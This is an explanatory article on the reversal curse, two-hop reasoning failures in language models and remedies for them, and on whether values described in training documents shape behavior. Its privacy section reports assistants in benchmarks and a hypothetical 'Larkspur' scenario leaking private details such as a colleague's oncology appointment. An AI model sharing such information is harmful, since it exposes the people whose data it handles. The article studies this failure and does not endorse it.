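# The reversal curse and two-hop failures: how reliably trained facts and described values reach behavior

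## What does it mean for a language model to learn a fact, and to act on it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and produces text. Such models learn many facts but can't always use them. The reversal curse, first described in 2023, is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. A two-hop failure is a failure to combine two facts that the model learned separately, as in the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?", which models often get wrong unless they write out the steps. Both failures are of interest partly for a practical reason: AI developers now train models on written descriptions of how the model is supposed to behave. Training works the same way on a sentence about a model's values as on any other fact, so whatever limits the use of facts may also limit how far a described value changes behavior.

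### Learning by predicting the next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model takes in a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In the textbook's example, the string is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To generate text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again on the longer string.

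Training uses the same prediction. For a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the training algorithm tries to make the following sum, the loss, as small as it can:

loss = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A term in this sum is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable there. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf". A model that gets better at predicting the last two words has, in one sense, learned who wrote the book.

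Each term in the formula scores the model's prediction of a word from the words before it. The sentence therefore trains the step from the title to Woolf, but no term trains the reverse step. A model could still generalize from one order to the other, as people do without noticing, but doing so would not change its loss on this sentence.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Meta pretrained its open model Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with a similar request about gravity. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose. In a common form called instruction tuning, each text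 pairs an instruction with a good response, and the loss covers only the response tokens. One textbook example pairs a request for someone's social security number with a refusal that cites the law and people's privacy.

Researchers also use fine-tuning to run controlled experiments. They invent facts about people or animals that do not exist, fine-tune a model on them, and test what it can do with them. The model cannot have seen these synthetic facts in pretraining. With natural facts, which a model learned from the web, researchers can't be sure which connections some web page had already stated. Synthetic facts make the experiment less realistic, however, because a few hundred fine-tuning examples are far fewer and less varied than the web's mentions of a real person such as Virginia Woolf.

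### Layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, set out in detail. A transformer is a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each token enters at the bottom as a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and every layer computes a new vector for it. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. The operation that connects tokens is attention, at heart a weighted sum: the new state of a token draws on the states of the tokens before it and gives more weight to the relevant ones. With the details left out, the state of token i at layer k+1 is

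hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = fₖ(h₁⁽ᵏ⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

The right-hand side contains no token after i. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the last word could refer to the chicken, if the sentence continues "was too tired", or to the road, if it continues "was too wide". The network computes its state for "it" from the words so far and does not revise that state when "tired" arrives. The right-hand side also contains nothing from any layer above k, so a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced.

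A forward pass runs once through the model's layers, from bottom to top, and yields the probabilities for one new token. The model therefore has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Unless the model has memorized the answer, some layer has to arrive at Texas before a later layer can use Texas to get to Austin. If Texas emerges too high in the stack, it comes too late to be used in that pass. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers found this sequence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even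 on short prompts.

A model can get around the limited number of layers in a single pass by writing out intermediate steps. If it first writes "Dallas is in Texas", those words become part of the input to the next pass, so Texas is available from the first layer on. The reasoning steps a model writes before it answers are called its chain of thought. Early users had to prompt for these steps with worked examples, but developers now train models to produce them by default. In latent reasoning, the model combines facts internally without writing out any steps.

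### A fact in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A language model can get a fact from its prompt or from training. A fact in the prompt consists of tokens with their own hidden states, which attention can draw on at every layer. The prompt doesn't change any weights, and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever the model learned this way is lost when the conversation ends. A fact learned in training lasts, but only as small adjustments to a great many weights. Attention then has no tokens stating the fact to draw on, so the network has to regenerate it from whatever cues the current prompt contains.

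In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues wrote small sets of facts about nonsense entities, such as that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on a set or put the set in its prompt, then scored whether the model preferred the correct conclusion (all troff are yomp) to the alternatives. The model scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much better with the facts in its prompt. The gap is wider still when the model must reverse a fact. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), nearly every version of GPT-3 scored 100 percent when the fact to be reversed was in the prompt. But the prompt helped very little when Lampinen and colleagues gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, and tested everything that followed from it.

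These experiments also show that people use the phrase "the model learned it" loosely. Lampinen and colleagues used correct answers to reworded training sentences to check that the model had taken in the material at all, and tested inferences separately. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, and whether it acts on the fact is a separate question.

Owain Evans, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI who has worked on many of these experiments, calls the harder route out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model has in front of it. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons in context if it writes that Swift was born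 in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. If it answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, with no written steps, it presumably joined the two facts within a forward pass. Evans concedes that one often cannot know whether a model reasoned or remembered, so he picked Swift and Cela because hardly anyone is likely to have written the pairing down.

Some of the reasoning may also happen earlier, during training. Evans cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk, and the model afterwards described itself as risk-loving. That model went from behavior to a description of it, whereas developers who teach values through documents need a model to go from a description to the behavior.

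### Description and demonstration

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a small, clear example of the opposite direction, from description to behavior. They fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious chatbots, such as one saying that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. They then prompted the model to reply as Pangolin and asked about the weather in English, to see whether it would answer in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Such a sentence is a description, meaning text about how a model behaves, while a transcript of Pangolin replying in German would be a demonstration.

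When a model is trained on demonstrations of answering in German, the tokens it learns to predict are the behavior itself, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write German. If it is instead trained on a description, such as "Pangolin answers in German", the loss falls as it becomes more likely to write "answers in German" after "Pangolin". A model could learn to do that perfectly and still reply in English, so any change in its behavior has to come from generalization.

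Descriptions are useful because demonstrations fit too many lessons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns from chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The chats are consistent with a taste for cheap and accessible things, a taste for American things, or only opinions about cheese. A description can state which of these the trainer meant. Li and colleagues therefore add a stage called midtraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its intended values. A value that a model learns from such text is a described value.

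*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The constitution's ethical standards include privacy, according to a commentary from the University of Oxford. Kutasov and colleagues say a key risk is that a model may memorize the constitution, and even recite it perfectly, without following it in its responses.

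Descriptions have some influence on behavior. In *Tell, don't show* (2023), Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans trained models on statements that conflicted with the patterns in the training examples, and the statements shifted the models' predictions. Simple word matching between the prompt and the memorized statements did not explain the shift. The influence grew with model size, though much less than scores on most benchmarks of the time did. Meinke and Evans left the mechanism open, but one possibility they raised is that the model retrieves the memorized statement when needed and reasons from it without writing out its reasoning.

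### An assistant that protects privacy

Suppose a developer trains the model behind an assistant called Larkspur on thousands of documents, including news items, a user guide and an interview with an engineer. Each document includes some version of the sentence "Larkspur protects people's privacy," but none contains a conversation with Larkspur. The model is then deployed in an office with a system prompt, a standing text that precedes the user's messages. The prompt names the assistant Larkspur and gives it access to email and a calendar, but doesn't mention personal information. Without using the word "privacy", a manager asks it to let a client know why Thursday's meeting has moved. The model finds in the calendar that a colleague, Dunne, has an appointment at an oncology clinic that morning. It can tell the client only that Dunne is unavailable, or it can say where Dunne will be, which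 is true and answers the request more fully.

Researchers have tested assistants on tasks like this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses 493 scenarios in which a model acts as an assistant that has already read calendars or emails with sensitive contents and must take a final action, such as sending a message. The model fails if it shares something unsuitable for the recipient. Knowing a norm doesn't reliably lead a model to follow it. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which runs similar tests with images, Qwen3-VL-30B was good at recognizing improper sharing when asked directly, but it still leaked images in over 90 percent of the cases where it should have shared none. GPT-5 leaked much less, though still often.

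In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell almost without error, from the hidden states of four models with seven or eight billion weights, whether a given disclosure was proper. Yet one of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked private information in 42.5 percent of 200 role-play scenarios. The classifier's success does not prove that a model uses the distinction. But when Wang and colleagues strengthened the signals for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing, leakage fell to 5 percent, so the ability to be discreet was present but ordinarily unused. These models learned about privacy from ordinary training, which contains many examples of discretion, whereas Larkspur's developer is relying on a single sentence.

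Training on "Larkspur protects people's privacy" strengthened the association from the name to the word "privacy". In the office task, the system prompt contains the name, and a calendar entry mentions a clinic. For the training to change the message to the client, the model has to connect the clinic with privacy, and privacy with leaving a detail out of the email. Unless it stops to write out its reasoning, it has to make these connections inside the network while composing an ordinary sentence about a meeting.

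To act on a fact about itself, a model must also recognize that the fact is about itself. Berglund and colleagues borrow an analogy from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude. After training on documents about Claude, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

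## What happens when a fact trained in one direction is asked for in the other?

The loss on a sentence stating a fact doesn't directly train a model to recall the fact in the reverse order, but the model might still generalize to that order. In August and September 2023, three research groups published evidence on whether models do this, each using a different method.

### Invented celebrities

In the main experiment of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a name and a description meant to be unique. They randomly split these into three sets of 30. In the first set, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third set had sentences in both orders,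 in separate documents. Each fact was written in 30 wordings per order, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models generalize. Every paraphrase kept the order of the original.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on all 3,600 short documents. They then asked about the first two sets, using prompts that did not occur in the training data. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. The largest model scored as follows:

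| Order in training | Asked in the forward direction | Asked in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 percent is partly due to the scoring, since a name is easier to reproduce word for word than a description. The zeros are harder to attribute to scoring. After training on sentences that opened with a celebrity's name, the model could often say who that person was, but it never produced the name when given the description.

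Training might make the correct name more probable without making it the most probable, so a wrong answer doesn't rule out partial learning. To check for this, the researchers compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, in three training runs at each of the four model sizes. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. As far as this test could detect, training had created no link from the description back to the name.

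The researchers also changed the set-up to help the models, without success. Reverse accuracy stayed at about zero across learning rates and batch sizes, and it did not rise with model size. Llama-1, a model family from Meta, did no better than GPT-3. With 40,000 documents, covering 100 facts per set in 100 wordings each, the smallest GPT-3 reached 99.9 percent in the forward direction on the description-first facts and 0.0 percent in reverse. The third set of celebrities was meant to help by showing 30 facts in both orders, so that a model could learn that facts stated in one order tend to appear in the other too, but the models did not extend this pattern to the other 60 facts. The failure also appeared when the researchers trained Llama-1 models on instructions instead of facts.

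The researchers acknowledge that a negative result like this is hard to prove, since a set-up they didn't try might work. The experiment alone also provides little evidence about pretraining.

### Real celebrities

The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on facts it had learned in pretraining. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. The researchers then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. They asked each question ten times, since a parent may have several children, and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it did not name Cruise when asked for her son.

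Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, mainly because they don't know what was in GPT-4's pretraining data. They suspect that web pages seldom mention a celebrity's parent before the celebrity, which would make this a natural case of the reversal curse, but they couldn't check. In a post about the paper, they noted that GPT-4 sometimes answered the Tom Cruise question correctly with other prompts. They expected it to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

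OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid giving out personal information, and the model may have carried this over to harmless questions about families. To rule that out, the researchers tested Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. The list of pairs came from GPT-4's forward answers, so it left out any pair that GPT-4 knew only from parent to child, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

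### Evidence from pretraining

The other two groups studied pretraining directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided the problem of unknown training data by pretraining models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a given date in Princeton, and tested them on the other half. These models had therefore been trained on such questions about tens of thousands of people, unlike GPT-3 in the celebrity experiment.

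Accuracy on the other half was still close to zero, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name, and even when the models had been trained on five differently worded biographies of each person with the sentences shuffled. Larger models and 50 times as much data made no difference. Accuracy rose only when the pretraining biographies put some attributes before the name, which meant the question no longer ran in the reverse direction.

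Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 percent of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could find the preceding verse by writing the verse number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. They attribute this to the many web pages where verse numbers appear both before and after the text, so that a model can learn to go from a verse to its number and back.

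The third line of evidence comes from Anthropic and works backward from a model's output to the texts that shaped it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how a model's output would change if one more copy of a given text joined its training data. In its classical form, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

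Here θ is the model's trained weights, and L(z, θ) is its loss on the training text z. The quantity f is what the researcher wants to explain, for example the log-probability of "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The gradients ∇f and ∇L give the directions of weight change that increase f and the loss on z fastest. H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. The result is large and positive when a small step of training on z would raise f.

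Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. The larger models generalized well in many respects. The texts that most influenced them shared a theme with the output and often had few words in common with it. But a training text had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the completion. Flipping the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. Similarly, when a model translated from English into Mandarin, training texts with the Mandarin first had far less influence than texts with the English first.

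Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions poorly match the effect of actually retraining a neural network, and that their search could cover only a fraction of the pretraining data. But their study examines models that learned from ordinary text, while the other two trained models on invented celebrities and invented biographies. Because the three studies share few weaknesses, their agreement is strong evidence that the models of 2023 learned a fact mostly in the direction in which the training text stated it.

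### The same fact in the prompt

GPT-3 could still reverse the sentence about the celebrity almost without error when Berglund, Tong and colleagues put it in the prompt. This rules out the simplest explanation of the curse, that the models did not grasp that "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "the director is Daphne Barrington" mean the same thing. Instead, they failed to find the sentence in their weights when the question supplied only its second half.

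A model could also get around the curse by writing the fact in the forward direction and then reversing it. But when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it has to think of Tom Cruise before it can write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The model needs another way to recall him, as GPT-4 had with the numbered verses of the Bible.

Models have to learn to reverse a fact even when it is stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on short passages that stated who was whose father and then asked for the son. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name, while the larger and newer Mistral-7B mostly avoided the error. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest GPT-2 completed such passages correctly 6 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the time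 after further training on 50,000 sets of invented family facts, many of them stated in both directions. Models of any recent size clearly have this ability.

### Objections

The finding drew a good deal of argument, some of it about logic. Several readers of a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also titled *The Reversal Curse*, thought it could be correct for a model not to swap the two sides of "is", because "Socrates is a man" does not imply "a man is Socrates". One reader also disputed the example in the paper's first abstract, that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany, pointing out that the ninth was Friedrich Ebert if the count starts in 1871.

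Other readers answered that the invented facts are clearly statements of identity, because the definite article in "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" shows that the phrase refers to one person. Even a cautious reader who did not treat "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" as an identity would still think of Barrington before a random stranger when asked about the film. The fine-tuned models gave her name no higher probability than a random name.

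The objection does show that a fair test must use the inverse relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states this generally. If the training sentence says that A stands in relation R to B, the reverse question must use the inverse relation, R⁻¹, because simply swapping A and B can produce a sentence that doesn't follow from the first.

Zhu and colleagues built a test that separates the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text stated only one side of each relation, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that father and son are inverses, but A still comes before B, as in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the training text but reverses the order. Under the best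 training conditions, the models answered the first kind of question correctly more than 95 percent of the time, so they had learned what the relations mean. They did far worse on the reversed questions. Relations such as "friend", which mean the same in both directions, showed a similar gap. This is the most direct reply to the objection about meaning, although it comes from small models and text built from templates.

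Another objection is that people also have trouble going backward. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forward than in reverse, and psychologists have found the same asymmetry in memory for lists. Allen-Zhu and Li concede that some of their reverse questions would be hard for a person too, so they added tests on Chinese idioms and poems that they believe many high-school graduates in China would find easy. GPT-4 had great difficulty with these as well. The size of the effect also differs. Someone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be slow to name her when asked who the first woman in space was, but has some chance of doing so. Berglund, Tong and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as the one in their fine-tuned models, which did no better than chance in the reverse direction. The comparison is loose because most of the human experiments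 test the order of items in a list, not facts about people.

The reversal curse is likely to matter mainly for rare or new facts. If people often need a fact in the reverse direction, some of them will write it that way, and a model trained on the web will learn it from them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues also expect large and varied training sets to hide the curse for well-known facts. The strongest practical objection to worrying about the curse is that the remaining failures would concern questions almost nobody asks, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. But most people and things appear in training sets only a few times, so a fact about them may never appear in the other order. The same problem affects new facts, such as a recent research result or a document that a developer has just written for the model to learn from, because nobody has yet had occasion to state them the other way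 round.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

How much of the effect remains in recent models depends on the kind of fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research, is the broadest test on real-world facts. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the start of 2026, on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. One fact concerns the bassist Bobby Paterson, who founded the band Love and Money with three musicians from an earlier group, Friends Again. The direct question asks for the bassist, whose name comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the reverse question gives his name and asks for the band.

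The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name after seeing the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. This test was meant to separate facts a model had never learned from facts it had learned but couldn't retrieve. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered direct questions about 82.9 percent of its stored facts and reverse questions about 74 percent. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in the reverse direction. The storage test favors direct questions, because both require the same name, but the gap persisted when the researchers no longer required facts to pass the test.

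The nine-point gap is much smaller than the collapse in reverse recall reported in 2023. When GPT-5 could reason in writing before answering, its reverse score rose by 19 points and its direct score by 12, leaving a gap of about two points. The smaller open models in the Gemma 3 family did not benefit in this way.

The models also did as well or better on reverse questions when they could choose from four possible answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. That may be right for many of these facts, since they probably also appear on the web in the other order. But the multiple-choice test can't confirm it, because a model that had learned a fact only in the forward direction could also pass. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall the band's bassist and check whether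 that is the person in the question.

The effect is still nearly complete when researchers control what a model has read. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion weights on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", and it scored close to zero when they asked for Bob's wife. Their change to the training data raised the score to 50 percent. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that remedies worked only when training made the model predict the first item of the fact as well as the second.

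These controlled experiments used models far smaller than GPT-5, and Calderon and colleagues could not know in which orders their 13 models had seen each fact. The nine-point gap therefore reflects how well a leading model does on facts that have had many chances to appear on the web in both orders. The evidence from small models suggests that the gap would be much larger for a new fact that such a model had read in only one order.

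## Why is the reverse direction missing, and can training supply it?

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob", and each name is a single token. After "Alice's husband is", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a token v is

p(v) − 1 if v is "Bob", and p(v) if v is any other token.

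A training step moves each score against its derivative, so it raises the score of "Bob" in this position and lowers all the others. As with the sentence about Woolf, no step trains the reverse prediction, which the model needs to complete "Bob's wife is".

Fine-tuning can even push a model toward wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the invented-celebrity test from *The Reversal Curse* with Gemini 1.5 Flash, scoring the right name against three wrong ones. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero. Regardless of the description, it picked the names of other celebrities, which it had learned to predict because they came at the end of their training sentences.

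The loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because all of a model's predictions depend on the same weights. An update that makes Bob more likely after Alice could, in principle, also make Alice more likely after Bob. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined why it doesn't in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In their simplest case, the score of y after x is one weight in a table, at row x and column y. Training on "x y" raises that weight, but the reverse question depends on the weight at row y and column x, which the update doesn't change. They proved that if tokens have vectors with enough dimensions, the loss on a reverse question stays high however low the training loss falls, even when the training set gives every other pair in both orders. A loss that treated the two orders alike would cause a different problem, since a model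 trained on "John is tall" would also learn "tall is John".

### A model small enough to solve

Ma and colleagues worked out a case closer to a real transformer. Their model has one attention layer, and its prompt has two tokens, an entity such as "Alice" and a relation such as "husband". Attention weighs the two equally. The model's trained weights amount to one matrix W, the product of two smaller steps in the layer, and the score of a candidate answer is

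score(answer) = ½ W[answer, entity] + ½ W[answer, relation]

The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband". This idealizes an old finding that a relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant direction between their vectors.

Many matrices would answer the training questions correctly. Under the assumptions of the analysis, gradient descent moves toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each correct answer above the alternatives by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, so a small norm roughly means that the matrix contains few patterns and that they are weak. The theorem states that after training on forward facts alone, this matrix scores the correct reverse answer no higher than other candidates of the same kind.

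Two couples are enough to see it. The training facts are "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The solution, multiplied by 12 to clear the fractions, is as follows, with the prompt's tokens across the top and the candidate answers down the side:

| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Carol** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
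| **Bob** | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Dan** | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For "Alice's husband", adding the first column to the last gives Bob 9 and everyone else −3, so the model answers correctly. For "Bob's wife", subtracting the last column from Bob's column gives Alice and Carol 2, and Bob and Dan −2. The model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one. The columns for Bob and Dan contain only zeros because neither name appeared in a training prompt, and filling them in would only have increased the norm.

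When Ma and colleagues trained such a model on ten pairs, the weights matched the theorem's prediction, and the reverse answers were no better than before training.

### The identity bridge

Their repair adds training statements that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these statements the identity bridge, which earlier researchers had used for two-hop questions. The matrix shows how such statements can still help with the question about Bob's wife.

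The part of W that tells one couple from another comes down to four numbers. Each is the lead that a right answer has over a wrong one:

| | Question names the wife | Question names the husband |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is a wife** | f | g |
| **Answer is a husband** | l | m |

The forward facts require l to be at least 1, and the reverse questions depend on g. The contribution of these four numbers to the nuclear norm is proportional to

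√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

With forward facts only, f and m are 0 and l is 1, so the expression equals 1 + |g| and is smallest when g is 0. The identity statements require f and m to be at least 1 as well. With f, l and m all equal to 1, the expression is 2.24 when g is 0 and 2 when g is 1. Including the reverse link now lowers the expression because a single pattern for the couple can produce all four entries. The rest of the matrix adds further terms, and Ma and colleagues prove that g remains positive with those terms included.

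The result only partly carried over to a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 random pairings of real first names. With the identity statements worded as above, the model never learned to reverse the facts. When asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60 percent of the time. It reached 50 percent on reverse questions only after the researchers reworded Alice's statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times.

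Even then, success depended on name length and weight decay. Accuracy was near 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10 percent when they were three tokens long. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training and so favors a small norm. Accuracy was 12 percent with weight decay set to 0.15, 55 percent at 0.30 and 33 percent at 0.45. The reworded statement also allows a shortcut, because its answer is the name that follows "wife of", and copying that name is easier to learn than reversing. The researchers tried to eliminate this shortcut but failed.

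### Writing the reverse order into the training text

A more direct fix is to train on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each text twice, once as written and once backward, with the model still reading from left to right. Reversing the word order breaks up names, turning "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". The researchers therefore also tried reversing the text while keeping names intact, and cutting it into segments of random length and reversing only the order of the segments.

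Results depended heavily on how the training text was reversed. In a test on pairs of invented entities with five-word names, ordinary training scored 0 percent on reverse questions, word-by-word reversal 2 percent, and reversal with intact names 100 percent. Reversing random segments also reached 100 percent, but only if the segments could be as long as a name. In another test, a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights trained on sentences about invented celebrities. When the sentences put the name first, its accuracy at finding the name from the description rose from 0 percent with ordinary training to 90 percent with intact names and 99 percent with random segments. When they put the description first, its accuracy at finding the description from the name rose from 4 percent to 70 percent with random segments, but only to 6 percent with intact names. Apparently the model has to see the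 item it must produce as an unbroken unit during training.

Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained a model of 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of ordinary text in both directions. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computation on two trillion tokens in the usual order. When given a parent and ten tries to name the celebrity child, the best reverse-trained version succeeded 10.4 percent of the time and the ordinary model 3.9 percent. The reverse-trained version lost some general ability, averaging 47.6 percent on nine standard benchmarks against 49.4 for the ordinary model. Reverse training also didn't fix every question. With invented biographies, reverse-trained models could name a person from all six attributes about 99 percent of the time but almost never from a birth date alone.

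Backward text is almost a second language for the model to learn. Lampinen and colleagues kept to ordinary prose and used the fact that models easily reverse statements in their prompt. They had a language model write down what followed from each training sentence. Their instructions gave an example with made-up words, that if trillips are taller than zax, then zax are shorter than trillips. In a more ambitious version, the prompt contained the whole training set and one document from it, and the model wrote out everything that followed from that document in light of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned on the original texts and these inferences. On the celebrity test, accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect, about the level the model reached with all the facts in its prompt.

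This leaves the training procedure alone and should work for any kind of inference a model can draw from a prompt. But the reasoning happens before anyone has asked the question, so a developer gets only the inferences the prompted model happened to write, and spends the computation whether or not anybody needs them.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that connected facts can partly substitute for the reversed sentence. They trained on an invented system of categories, with nonsense words in place of real ones, and the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals without any added inferences. They attribute this to other sentences that offer a second route. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse it, but if it has also read that eagles have wings, that fact can help it connect eagles with birds. Adding the inferences still improved the results considerably.

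A model that can't produce the reverse answer may still be able to recognize it. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, used this to make training data from facts about real parents and children. For each parent, four existing models scored candidate children by how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is". The top candidate became the training answer for a small new model. These answers were right for 90.7 percent of parents in the main test, compared with 75.2 percent when the existing models scored each child's name after the parent's, with a correction for common names. The small models named a correct child 78 percent of the time after training on the first set of answers and 63 percent after training on the second. The main test covered only facts that one of the existing models already held from child to parent, but the advantage also appeared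 on a set without that filter.

### Predicting words from both sides

Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. A masked language model such as BERT (2018) reads a sentence with some words blanked out and learns to fill the blanks from the words on both sides. A masked diffusion model trains in much the same way, but the number of blanks varies from a few words to the whole text. It generates text by starting with all blanks and filling them in over several passes. When "Alice" is blanked out in "Alice's husband is Bob", either model learns to predict Alice from Bob.

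Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether this is what makes the difference. They compared ordinary next-word training with two alternatives. One was a masked model. The other was an ordinary left-to-right model that first read a copy of the sentence with blanks in it and then had to predict the complete sentence. Most of the facts in training appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. For the test facts, only the forward direction appeared. Ordinary training stayed near zero. The alternatives did better, until the researchers stopped ever blanking out the source, meaning the item that comes first in the training sentence (here, Alice):

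| Test facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with blanked copies | Either one, source never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
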